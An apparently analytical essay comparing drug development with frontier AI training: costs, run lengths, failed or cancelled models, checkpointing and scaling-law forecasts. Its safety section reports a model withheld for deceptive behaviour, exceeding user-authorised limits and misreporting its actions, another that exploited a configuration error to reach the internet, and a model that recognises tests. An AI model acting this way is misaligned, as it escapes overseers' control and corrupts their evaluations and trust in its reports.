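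Even a real improvement in Phase I would leave the main problem unsolved, which is knowing whether acting on the target will relieve the disease. Jayatunga and colleagues conclude that AI is good at designing or finding molecules with drug-like properties. Such molecules can reach the right part of the body in sufficient amounts without poisoning the patient, but they may still not treat the disease. A test can predict safety well but effectiveness poorly.

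Zasocitinib is a pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Takeda, a Japanese company, bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Two Phase III trials enrolled 1,801 patients, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. After 16 weeks, 77% of patients on the drug in one trial and 74% in the other had a clear or almost clear scalp. The figures were 7% and 13% on placebo, and 42% and 30% on Otezla, an established pill.

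In June 2026 the drug also outperformed Sotyktu, a competing pill from Bristol Myers Squibb, in a direct comparison. More than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. In September, Takeda announced that the FDA had accepted its application for priority review and aimed to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

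This is the best clinical evidence so far that computational design can produce a better drug. But Sotyktu was the first drug of its type, as Chu notes in *Takeda's zasocitinib bests Sotyktu in phase III psoriasis trial*, and it had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis in people. This gave zasocitinib a major advantage, because Nimbus mainly had to find a molecule that blocked the protein better. Laboratory tests can predict how well a molecule does this, and a faster search is most useful when r is high. The term "AI-designed" is also loose. Scannell points out that companies now apply it to computational chemistry and other methods they have used for decades.

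Rentosertib is a test of the harder claim that AI can choose the right target. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) credits the company's software with identifying the target and designing the molecule. The drug blocks the protein TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine (2026) says nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis.

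DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* reports that the company finished early discovery in 18 months after making and testing only 78 molecules. It reached the human testing stage in less than two years, compared with the typical four or five. Saving two to three years would make the average 14-year route from idea to launch about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

In the Phase IIa trial, 71 Chinese patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main sign of benefit was in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. The result is encouraging, but each group was small because the trial split its patients among several doses and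 a placebo, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that worsens over years.

A Phase III trial should show much more clearly whether the drug slows the loss of lung capacity. It will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and follow each for 52 weeks. The first patient received a dose in September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of the trial if all goes well, about twice as long as all of early discovery took.

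The British company BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target for BEN-2293, a skin treatment for atopic dermatitis, a common form of eczema. In April 2023 the company announced that patients in a Phase IIa trial had tolerated the drug well, but that it had not reduced itching or inflammation significantly more than a placebo. Drugs that fail in Phase II usually fail because they don't work well enough.

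### Will AI improve prediction as well as speed?

Optimists about AI point out that drugs fail mostly because researchers misunderstand the disease. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, written for the consultancy BCG, Jayanth argues that AI could raise success rates in Phases II and III by helping researchers understand what drives a disease and choose better targets. AI could combine genetic data, medical records and laboratory results that no single researcher could take in. Insilico also uses software that is supposed to predict the outcomes of its trials.

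Genetics has already given researchers better tests for some cancers and rare diseases, because they can identify the fault that causes the disease and find the patients who have it. If AI could do the same for common diseases, even a small increase in r would be valuable under the selection model, especially now that companies can test so many candidates.

Scannell expects AI to have only a modest effect on the industry's productivity in the near term. An AI system needs plenty of training data that resemble the problem it has to solve, and the data are worst for the diseases that most need new drugs. If animal and cell tests do not show which drugs work in people, a system trained on their results will learn to predict test results rather than effects in people.

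Much of the published research is also unreliable. *Managing risks in drug discovery* describes an attempt to reproduce 53 landmark cancer studies, in which researchers confirmed the main findings of only six. In a review of 57 drug discovery projects, companies ended more than two thirds after finding major discrepancies with the published data. The paper adds that "reproducibility" has no precise definition, so these figures are rough. Animal results are a weak guide too. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies translated into randomised human trials.

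Data from people would be far more useful, but there are few examples to learn from. Doctors can observe the effects of approved drugs in patients, and Scannell and Bosley put the number of these molecules at only about 1,000. Failed programmes add thousands more examples, but many failed for commercial reasons, so we learn nothing about biology from them. Language models, by comparison, train on trillions of words. More of the small early trials that Teslo recommends would provide more data from people.

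Companies also have a stronger incentive to design molecules than to improve the tests, because a patent protects a new molecule, while a better test helps competitors too. Once a company has used a better test to find a promising target and shown in an early trial that the target matters, competitors can develop their own drugs against it. Scannell notes that about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials in 2018, chosen with cell and animal tests that almost everyone involved considered inadequate.

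The sceptics' argument is strongest for common diseases with many causes, and it is partly about money. Governments or large companies could pay for better human data, which would give AI more to learn from. For now, the clinical evidence that AI designs better molecules is stronger than the evidence that it chooses better targets. Analysts would need results from about 115 programmes to tell a true Phase II success rate of 40% from the usual 28% with reasonable confidence. Programmes with new targets, such as rentosertib's, would be the most informative.

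## Records of frontier training runs: cost, duration and failure

Public databases list thousands of clinical trials, but frontier training runs have no such register. Developers announce the models they release but seldom say what the training cost or which runs they abandoned. The best evidence on cost comes from two stock-market listings, the logs of two open research projects and documents that one company showed its investors. In all five cases, most of the compute went to something other than the final runs.

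### How much of the compute goes to final runs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on compute for research and development with what it cost to train the models they released. The article appeared in the newsletter of Epoch AI, an institute that collects data on AI development. Two of the companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, and estimated the cost of each model's final run as

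cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. The assumed utilisation was 15% to 35% for pre-training and lower for reinforcement learning, and the assumed price was $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

The figures for OpenAI, the third company, come from Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. Investor documents list OpenAI's compute costs as $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion in total. If the costs were spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion. The documents date from September 2024, so they rely on projections for the last quarter.

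Final runs took about $480 million of the $5 billion, and most of that probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that this model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for 90 to 165 days. For example, 60,000 chips for 130 days at $2 per chip per hour would cost $374 million. Using the low end of every range, including the hourly price, gives $130 million, and using the high ends gives $1.2 billion.

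The two open projects counted chip-hours directly. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the count for the Olmo 3 models, including the experiments and failed runs that preceded them. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed in nine months.

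| Developer or project | Period | Compute for research and final training | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| Olmo 3 | Whole project | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% |
| Moshi | Whole project | About 3 million chip-hours | Under 4% |

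Denain and Wu warn that the error bars on the three company figures are wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% confidence interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This lower estimate is probably too low, because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo.

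The cost formula itself seems sound. It implies that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of the largest Olmo 3 pre-training run, takes 1.1 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, and the Olmo 3 run took 1.05 million.

Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips do less calculation per dollar in experiments, where they stand idle while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test. If utilisation were twice as high in final runs as in experiments, the 9.6% of OpenAI's spending that went to final runs would have bought 17.5% of the FLOP. Morrison and colleagues argue that counting FLOP would make the gap between experiments and final runs larger, but lower utilisation in experiments makes it smaller.

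The final run's share of compute also depends on how new the work is. When Kyutai built Moshi, final training took 15.5% of the compute spent on its fairly conventional language model, but only 3.9% of the compute spent on pre-training its novel speech model. In Olmo 3, final runs took 31.5% of the compute for pre-training but less than 10% for each later stage, where the team tried many recipes before choosing one. An earlier study of Olmo models, which focused on pre-training, found that development took about half of the compute. Morrison and colleagues say development's share has since risen to about 82% because training has more stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

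### The comparison with drug spending

Human trials account for 69% of drug companies' spending per approved drug, excluding the cost of capital, and Phase III alone accounts for about a third. The final training runs of the three AI companies accounted for 10% to 23% of compute spending, which excludes salaries, whereas the drug figures include them. According to Epoch AI's expense breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff in the first half. Adding all staff costs lowers the final runs' share of the total to roughly 17% at MiniMax and 9% at Z.ai.

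The comparison with clinical trials therefore looks weak on cost. If experiments were free, the three companies' compute budgets would cover between 4 and 10 times as many final runs, whereas if early drug research were free, the same budget would cover only 1.45 times as many drugs. But automating researchers would not make experiments free, because they would still need chips. A developer that automated all its research staff might run short of compute for experiments well before it ran short of compute for final runs.

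We also don't know how the other 77% to 90% of compute spending is split among small-scale experiments, generating training data, near-frontier experiments and large models that the company never released. OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion would have paid for nine more sets of final runs as expensive as the 2024 set, or for more than 900 tests that each cost 1% as much as that set. If much of the money went to near-frontier experiments and unreleased models, large runs could still account for most of the compute.

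Kyutai apparently trained at full scale many times while developing Moshi, its speech model. Leaving aside the language model, for which Kyutai shared only totals, the project's logs cover 3,534 runs. The 19 largest took 30% of these runs' compute, or about five chip-years each, roughly as much as the speech model's final pre-training run. A company whose final run costs hundreds of millions of dollars cannot repeat it as freely, but it can do many runs at the scale of older frontier models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that a laboratory with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once. OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of its compute for research and training.

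Annual shares can also understate how much a final run limits other work while it lasts. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. If OpenAI had the equivalent of about 200,000 in mid-2024, training GPT-4.5 occupied between a fifth and a half of that capacity for months. Researchers who needed those chips for experiments had to wait. The Arcee team similarly had little cluster time left for post-training.

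### How long runs last, and why they will not get much longer

Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.3 to 1.5. The estimate is based on 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Frontier runs still take months, while the median Phase 3 trial takes 3.8 years.

Very long runs waste money because chips and algorithms improve while the model trains. A competitor that starts later can use the better ones and may overtake a developer that began a year earlier. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date and has to commit to its chips and algorithms when the run starts. If progress makes training G times as efficient each year, a run of L years starts with methods that are G^L times less efficient than those available at the deadline, but it has L years to use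 them. The amount of useful training is therefore proportional to

L × G^(−L),

which is greatest when L = 1/ln G.

Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. Multiplying these gives G = 4.05, so the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate for the longest worthwhile run (90% confidence interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). If training time keeps growing as it has, frontier runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

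In this simple model, a developer loses little by stopping a run somewhat earlier than the best length. A six-month run achieves 94% as much as a run of the best length, and a three-month run achieves 67%. Faster research also makes shorter runs preferable, whereas drug trials cannot shrink in this way. If AI systems sped up algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, the best length would fall to 4.6 months.

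The model assumes smooth progress and leaves out adding new chips during a run, which Epoch AI thinks developers could do with some engineering effort. It also shows only what is worthwhile for one developer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in compute.

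Reinforcement learning may be harder to shorten than pre-training, because the model has to finish its attempts at a task before training can use them. For Olmo 3, producing the attempts took about eight times as long as the training step that followed, and the chips reserved for training were idle about 75% of the time. Morrison and colleagues found that adding more chips to produce attempts did not fully solve the problem, because the rest still had to wait for a few very long answers. If future models practise on tasks that take hours, each round of training could include hours of waiting. That is still far less than the years a clinical trial may need, but the waits would add up over many successive rounds.

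Getting from an idea to a released model takes longer than the training run itself. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September 2024, and OpenAI released it early in 2025. Some of that gap must have gone to post-training and testing, but OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so we cannot calculate the fraction of development time that training runs take, although we could for clinical trials.

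### Four models that disappointed or never came out

No one outside the companies can calculate a failure rate for frontier runs, because that would require a count of the runs that developers abandoned. The Moshi logs contain such a count at a smaller scale. Of the 3,534 runs, 1,472 (42%) performed so badly that Kyutai could not use them even to choose settings. These runs took only about a tenth of the compute, since nearly all were small and only four used more than a chip-year. In drug development, by contrast, nearly two thirds of the money spent on trials goes to drugs that fail.

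The only evidence for frontier models comes from individual cases. These show how a model can disappoint, but they are little help in estimating how often this happens, because a run that failed quietly would not have been reported.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4.5 and released it, so the run was not a technical failure, but the company did not follow it with a larger one. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although its development as a whole probably took more. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. It thinks OpenAI avoided a larger run mainly because it would have taken more time and compute while the company was under pressure from competitors. On that view, the smaller run was a commercial choice, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger runs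 once it had learned to scale up post-training.

Meta planned to release Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, with open weights that anyone could download. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions reported discussions about abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Dropping Behemoth to avoid releasing an open model would also be a commercial choice, though disappointing performance may have made the choice easier.

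The evidence of disappointing performance is better for Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google previewed it in May 2026 and promised it for June. Business Today's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro delayed; Performance falls short of expectations* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the model was too weak at programming. In late June Google added programming examples to the training data, but the model improved less than the company had hoped, and Google restarted training. It is unclear whether this meant repeating pre-training or only the cheaper stages after it.

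On 30 September, Google announced a larger model, Gemini 4 Argon, and a spokesperson said that the company no longer planned to release Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Khaleej Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* describes this as a decision to focus on Gemini 4. The weakness of Gemini 3.5 Pro probably also played a part, since a weak model is less worth repairing when a stronger one is nearly ready. Changes in management may have contributed too. During the delay, Google reorganised its AI laboratory, DeepMind, its chief executive stepped aside, and several leaders of the Gemini project left.

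According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI cancelled the release in September 2026, only weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, because the new model did not meet the company's safety standards. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, relaying Reuters, adds that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised and did not always report its actions accurately. The Wall Street Journal reported that it behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor. It had improved in other respects and was less likely to avoid doing the work it was given. OpenAI did not give a new release date.

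None of these accounts describes a run that broke down for technical reasons. Such breakdowns may be rare at this scale, but developers also have little reason to publicise them and can often repair the damage.

### What a developer can rescue from a bad run

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and everything else needed to resume the run. If a chip fails or the loss suddenly rises, engineers can go back to the last good checkpoint, change a setting or skip some data, and continue. A 100-day run with 20 interruptions at random times and a checkpoint every six hours would lose an average of three hours of work per interruption, or 60 hours in total, which is 2.5% of its length. Without checkpoints, the run would have to finish all 100 days uninterrupted, and at the same rate of interruptions the chance of that is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 500 million.

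Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if engineers notice the problem. A fault that shows up in the loss may delay a team by hours, while a weakness that appears only when the finished model is used to write software can delay it by months, as Google apparently found. Even when a fault is visible, checkpoints do not always prevent lost time. The final reinforcement learning for the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

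A committee that monitors a clinical trial can also review early results and stop the trial if the drug is harmful or clearly doesn't work. But it cannot return the patients to the condition they were in six months earlier and try a different dose.

Developers can also hedge during a run. At one stage the Olmo team trained two copies of its model in parallel, each on half of the chips, then merged them by combining their parameters. It did the same with two fine-tuning runs that used different learning rates, which control how much each training example changes the model. If one copy had turned out badly, the team could have continued with the other. A drug company can test two doses in parallel, but it has no equivalent of merging the models.

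When a model disappoints, the most valuable part left to reuse is usually the base model, the result of pre-training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the base and a first round of fine-tuning took 1.12 million chip-hours. The remaining post-training took 97,000, or about 8% of the total. If that last part had failed, the team could have repeated it without redoing the other 92%. The team also used the same base for a second model, which follows instructions without long reasoning and took only 7,000 more chip-hours.

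This advantage will shrink if post-training becomes more expensive. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to take a growing share of compute, because models are producing longer chains of reasoning and learning to use tools. The advantage also disappears if the fault is in the base model.

Drug companies can also salvage something from a failed trial. The data may show which patients responded, and a drug that is safe but ineffective against one disease may work against another. But the company then has to recruit patients for a new trial. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general access to Google's Argon model on 13 October, about four months after Gemini 3.5 Pro was due. A company whose drug fails in Phase III can rarely offer patients a better one that quickly.

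### One run tests many changes

A Phase III trial compares one treatment with a placebo or an existing drug, so researchers can attribute any difference to the treatment. A frontier run combines many changes to the data, network design and training method. The developer cannot afford a second run without the changes, so it learns whether the combination works but not what each change contributed.

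Combining changes makes runs more productive than trials if most of the changes work, but one mistake can then spoil the run for all of them. If each of 20 changes independently had a 2% chance of spoiling the run, the run would succeed only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), compared with 90% for five changes. Developers therefore have good reason to test changes separately first and leave out any they do not trust.

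*Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with the largest runs may prefer proven methods for this reason, while those with less compute have more to gain from risky ideas that could save a lot of it. Even if expensive final runs rarely fail, they may therefore limit research by discouraging developers from trying unusual ideas at full scale. Records of completed runs would not show this effect, because they leave out the ideas that developers rejected beforehand. How much this slows progress depends on how many of those ideas would have worked, and no developer has published figures on that.

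### Safety tests and pauses

GPT-6.1 Astra finished training and improved on its predecessor in some ways, but it did not reach the public. In the past, developers used release tests mainly to decide which safeguards to add. If more models fail these tests outright, the last stage of AI development will look more like that of drug development, where an effective compound can still fail because it is unsafe.

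The testing has become extensive. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers, among other things, whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how it performs on cybersecurity. Outside experts carried out some of the tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the report runs to 217 pages, and quotes Google's statement that the results of attempts to provoke bad behaviour "satisfied required launch thresholds". Google sets those thresholds itself. It also took part in a voluntary US government process for giving officials access to models before release.

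So far the visible delays are short. Google gave selected partners access to Argon on 30 September and opened it to everyone 13 days later, while the FDA took an average of 16 months to review a drug between 2000 and 2012. Google presumably did most of its testing before the announcement, so the full delay was longer, but it must have fitted into the few months the company took to finish the model.

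Safety tests for models can be quick because a developer with enough chips can run many copies at once. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one task in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 tasks without misbehaviour, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. A drug company that wants to rule out an equally rare side effect has to find 3,000 patients and wait to see whether any of them develop it.

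That calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it would in real use. According to thezvi, Argon is much more likely than earlier Gemini models to recognise that it is being tested, though the evidence on how this affects the results is mixed. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, running ten times as many tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves in real use. The tests would have low predictive validity, like the animal models that mislead drug researchers. Regulators might then ask for evidence from real use, such as several months of access for a small group of customers. More chips could not shorten that period, and release would take as long as some clinical trials.

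Developers also sometimes stop training. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted less than a month. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

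The FDA can also halt a trial for safety reasons, and the company must satisfy the agency before continuing. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume. If the law required developers to get permission from an outside body, training would be much more like drug development, especially if that body took months to decide.

The stage at which such a requirement applied would matter as much as how long it took. Rules on training and internal use would delay the research itself, while rules on release would mainly delay revenue and customers' access. A drug company earns nothing from a medicine until the FDA approves it, but an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments. Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra kept the model out of OpenAI's products but did not necessarily keep it out of the company's research. The September pause went further. KSL's *OpenAI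 resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it stopped internal use of the most advanced models as well as reinforcement learning.

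## Scaling experiments: how well small runs predict large ones

Developers can forecast much of the result of a frontier run from smaller runs, which may be one reason few frontier runs seem to fail. If these forecasts are good, small experiments predict the results of frontier runs much better than cell and animal tests predict how drugs will work in people, and automating them would help more than automating those tests. Researchers have checked the forecasts by training models of many sizes with the same methods. They can predict loss well, but they have more trouble predicting which training data will work best, and the most trouble predicting how well a model will do a particular task.

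### Extrapolating a scaling law

The basic scaling law gives a model's loss L as a function of its training compute C:

L(C) = E + aC^(−b).

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however long the developer trained, because nobody can predict exactly which word a writer will use next. Training can remove the rest of the loss, which is the second term. The constant a sets the size of this term, and the exponent b sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. With b = 0.15, ten times as much compute reduces it by 29%. Developers fit E, a and b to the losses of several small models, then extend the curve to the compute of the planned run.

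This form follows from a more detailed law that separates the number of parameters N from the number of tokens D, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, explain:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Training compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can enlarge the model only by training it on less text. With the best split between the two, the removable loss is proportional to C^(−b), where b = αβ/(α+β) and α and β are the scaling exponents for model size and data. If α and β are both 0.3, b is 0.15.

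Suppose a developer's largest test run uses 10²² FLOP and reaches a loss of 2.40, and the fit gives E = 1.70 and b = 0.15. The removable part of the loss is then 2.40 − 1.70 = 0.70. With 1,000 times as much compute, that part should shrink by a factor of 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8, to 0.25. The total loss would then be 1.95. The table shows how the result changes if b is really 0.14.

| Compute relative to the largest test run | Predicted loss (b = 0.15) | Actual loss (b = 0.14) | Extra compute needed to reach the predicted loss |
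|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.196 | 2.207 | 18% |
| 100 times | 2.051 | 2.067 | 39% |
| 1,000 times | 1.948 | 1.966 | 64% |

After three orders of magnitude, the forecast is off by only 0.018, but the developer would need 64% more compute to make up the difference. That is about the combined effect of five improvements, each with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. A forecast can therefore be accurate enough to show that a run is going well without being precise enough to show which of two similar methods is better.

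A wrong estimate of E can throw the prediction off by more. Suppose the developer has test runs at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. A law with E = 1.50 and b = 0.124 can match the first law's loss to within about 0.01 at all three, but at 10²⁵ FLOP it predicts a loss of 1.88 instead of 1.95. Under the first law, reaching 1.88 would take about eight times that much compute.

Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem when they fitted the law several times, each time to a different sample of 128 runs with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart farther from it, mainly because the estimates of E varied so much. Forecasts for models about ten times larger were still good.

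### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known forecast of a frontier run is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI could not practically tune its methods on a run that large, so it looked for methods that behaved predictably at every size. It fitted a scaling law with an irreducible loss term to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the final run began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on internal company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI reports that the prediction was highly accurate but gives no figure for the error.

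OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. For each group, it used results from models trained with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute to extrapolate the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem). It registered the predictions before GPT-4's training ended. They were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

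Another task, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. A developer extrapolating from the smaller models would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse.

OpenAI chose which forecasts to publish, and we don't know how many others it made. But *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) describes testing ideas on small models and extrapolating to the final run as a common way to build large models. Newer forecasts have also succeeded at smaller scales. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a model trained with eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit matched the predicted curves for both loss and benchmark score.

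### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A forecast is useful only if the developer can find good hyperparameters for the large model. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that the training program does not adjust by itself. The best values for a small model are often wrong for a large one. Developers can't search for the right values at full scale because, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out, they can typically train a frontier model only once at the largest size.

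In 2021, Greg Yang and colleagues introduced maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for adjusting a network's settings as the network gets wider. The width d is the number of values that one layer passes to the next, and each value in the next layer is a weighted sum of all d of them. When a training step changes the d weights in a coordinated way, their effects add up, and the sum changes about d times as much as it would if only one weight changed. At the same learning rate, the sums in a network 16 times as wide would therefore change about 16 times as much at each step, which could make training unstable.

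μP prevents this by dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by d. It also draws their initial weights with a variance of 1/d, so that the sums start at about the same size in every network. The developer tries many learning rates on a narrow model, picks the best, rescales it, and trains the wide model once. A learning rate of 0.008 at a width of 256, for example, becomes 0.0005 at a width of 4,096.

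In their main test, Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The search took about 7% of the compute needed for one pre-training run of the large model, according to *σTransfer* (2026). *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) mentions another successful transfer, from 13 million to 350 million parameters, but warns that the rules for transferring settings may not work for the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each adjustment), the length of training or the design of the network.

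Later research has extended the method and found more limits. The original rules covered only width, and they help mainly early in training, according to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026). For longer runs, developers must also adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Theory lags behind practice. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Hayou with the first formal proof that learning rates transfer across widths, published in 2026, but the proof applies only to linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

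Larger models also work well with a wider range of settings. When Lourie and colleagues picked settings at random, 7.9% of the choices came close to the best result for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher would need 37 random tries to have a 95% chance of finding at least one good choice for the small model, but only 10 for the larger one. Drug researchers also estimate human doses from animal doses, but they still have to check them in Phase 1 trials.

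### Why the first influential scaling law was wrong

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws that guided many developers. They concluded that developers with more compute should mostly make the model larger and add only a little text. In their fit, the best number of parameters grew as compute to the power of 0.88, so 1,000 times as much compute called for 437 times as many parameters but only 2.3 times as many tokens of text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, which would mean about 32 times as many of each for the same increase in compute. By then, developers had trained several large models on too little text.

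*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) traces the error by reproducing the exponent of 0.88 and then correcting the method one step at a time.

The first correction was to count the last layer of the network, which turns internal values into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues had left it out of their parameter count, an omission that matters mainly for small models. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the last layer accounts for about 80% of the calculation in a network with four layers of width 256, but less than 1% in a network with 96 layers of width 12,288. Including it reduced the exponent to 0.70.

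Kaplan and colleagues also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.57 billion tokens of every run. A model with 10 million parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would finish after 200 million tokens, while the learning rate was still rising. Models with small compute budgets therefore needed more text than they should have, which made the best model size for those budgets look too small and its growth with compute look too steep. Shortening the warm-up lowered the exponent to 0.60, and tuning the settings separately for each model size lowered it to 0.52, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues had found.

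Small models can provide useful evidence, but the problem was that they are easy to test badly. The mistake wasted a lot of compute, although the resulting models still worked.

Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning also explains why later researchers found scaling laws unreliable for models with fewer than 100 million parameters. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, they could see no law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training also cut the forecast's squared error by 98%. How they counted parameters mattered much less, although they were predicting loss and not the best split between parameters and text.

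These results strengthen the case for automating AI research. The smallest models train in under an hour on a single chip, so an automated researcher could train hundreds of them for each idea, which few human teams bother to do.

### Choosing training data with small models

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how well small runs predict large ones by taking every candidate to the final stage of testing, which drug researchers cannot ethically do. The candidates were 25 data recipes, which combined different text sources and filtering methods. The team trained models on each recipe at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points at each size, for a total of 1,050 models. The project took about 820,000 chip-hours.

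Each recipe's final score was the average accuracy of its billion-parameter models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The 25 recipes form 300 pairs, and the researchers checked how often results from small models correctly predicted the better recipe in a pair. Results from models with 150 million parameters did so for about 80% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

We can convert this into a correlation. If the scores in the small and large runs follow a normal distribution, then

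share of pairs ranked correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

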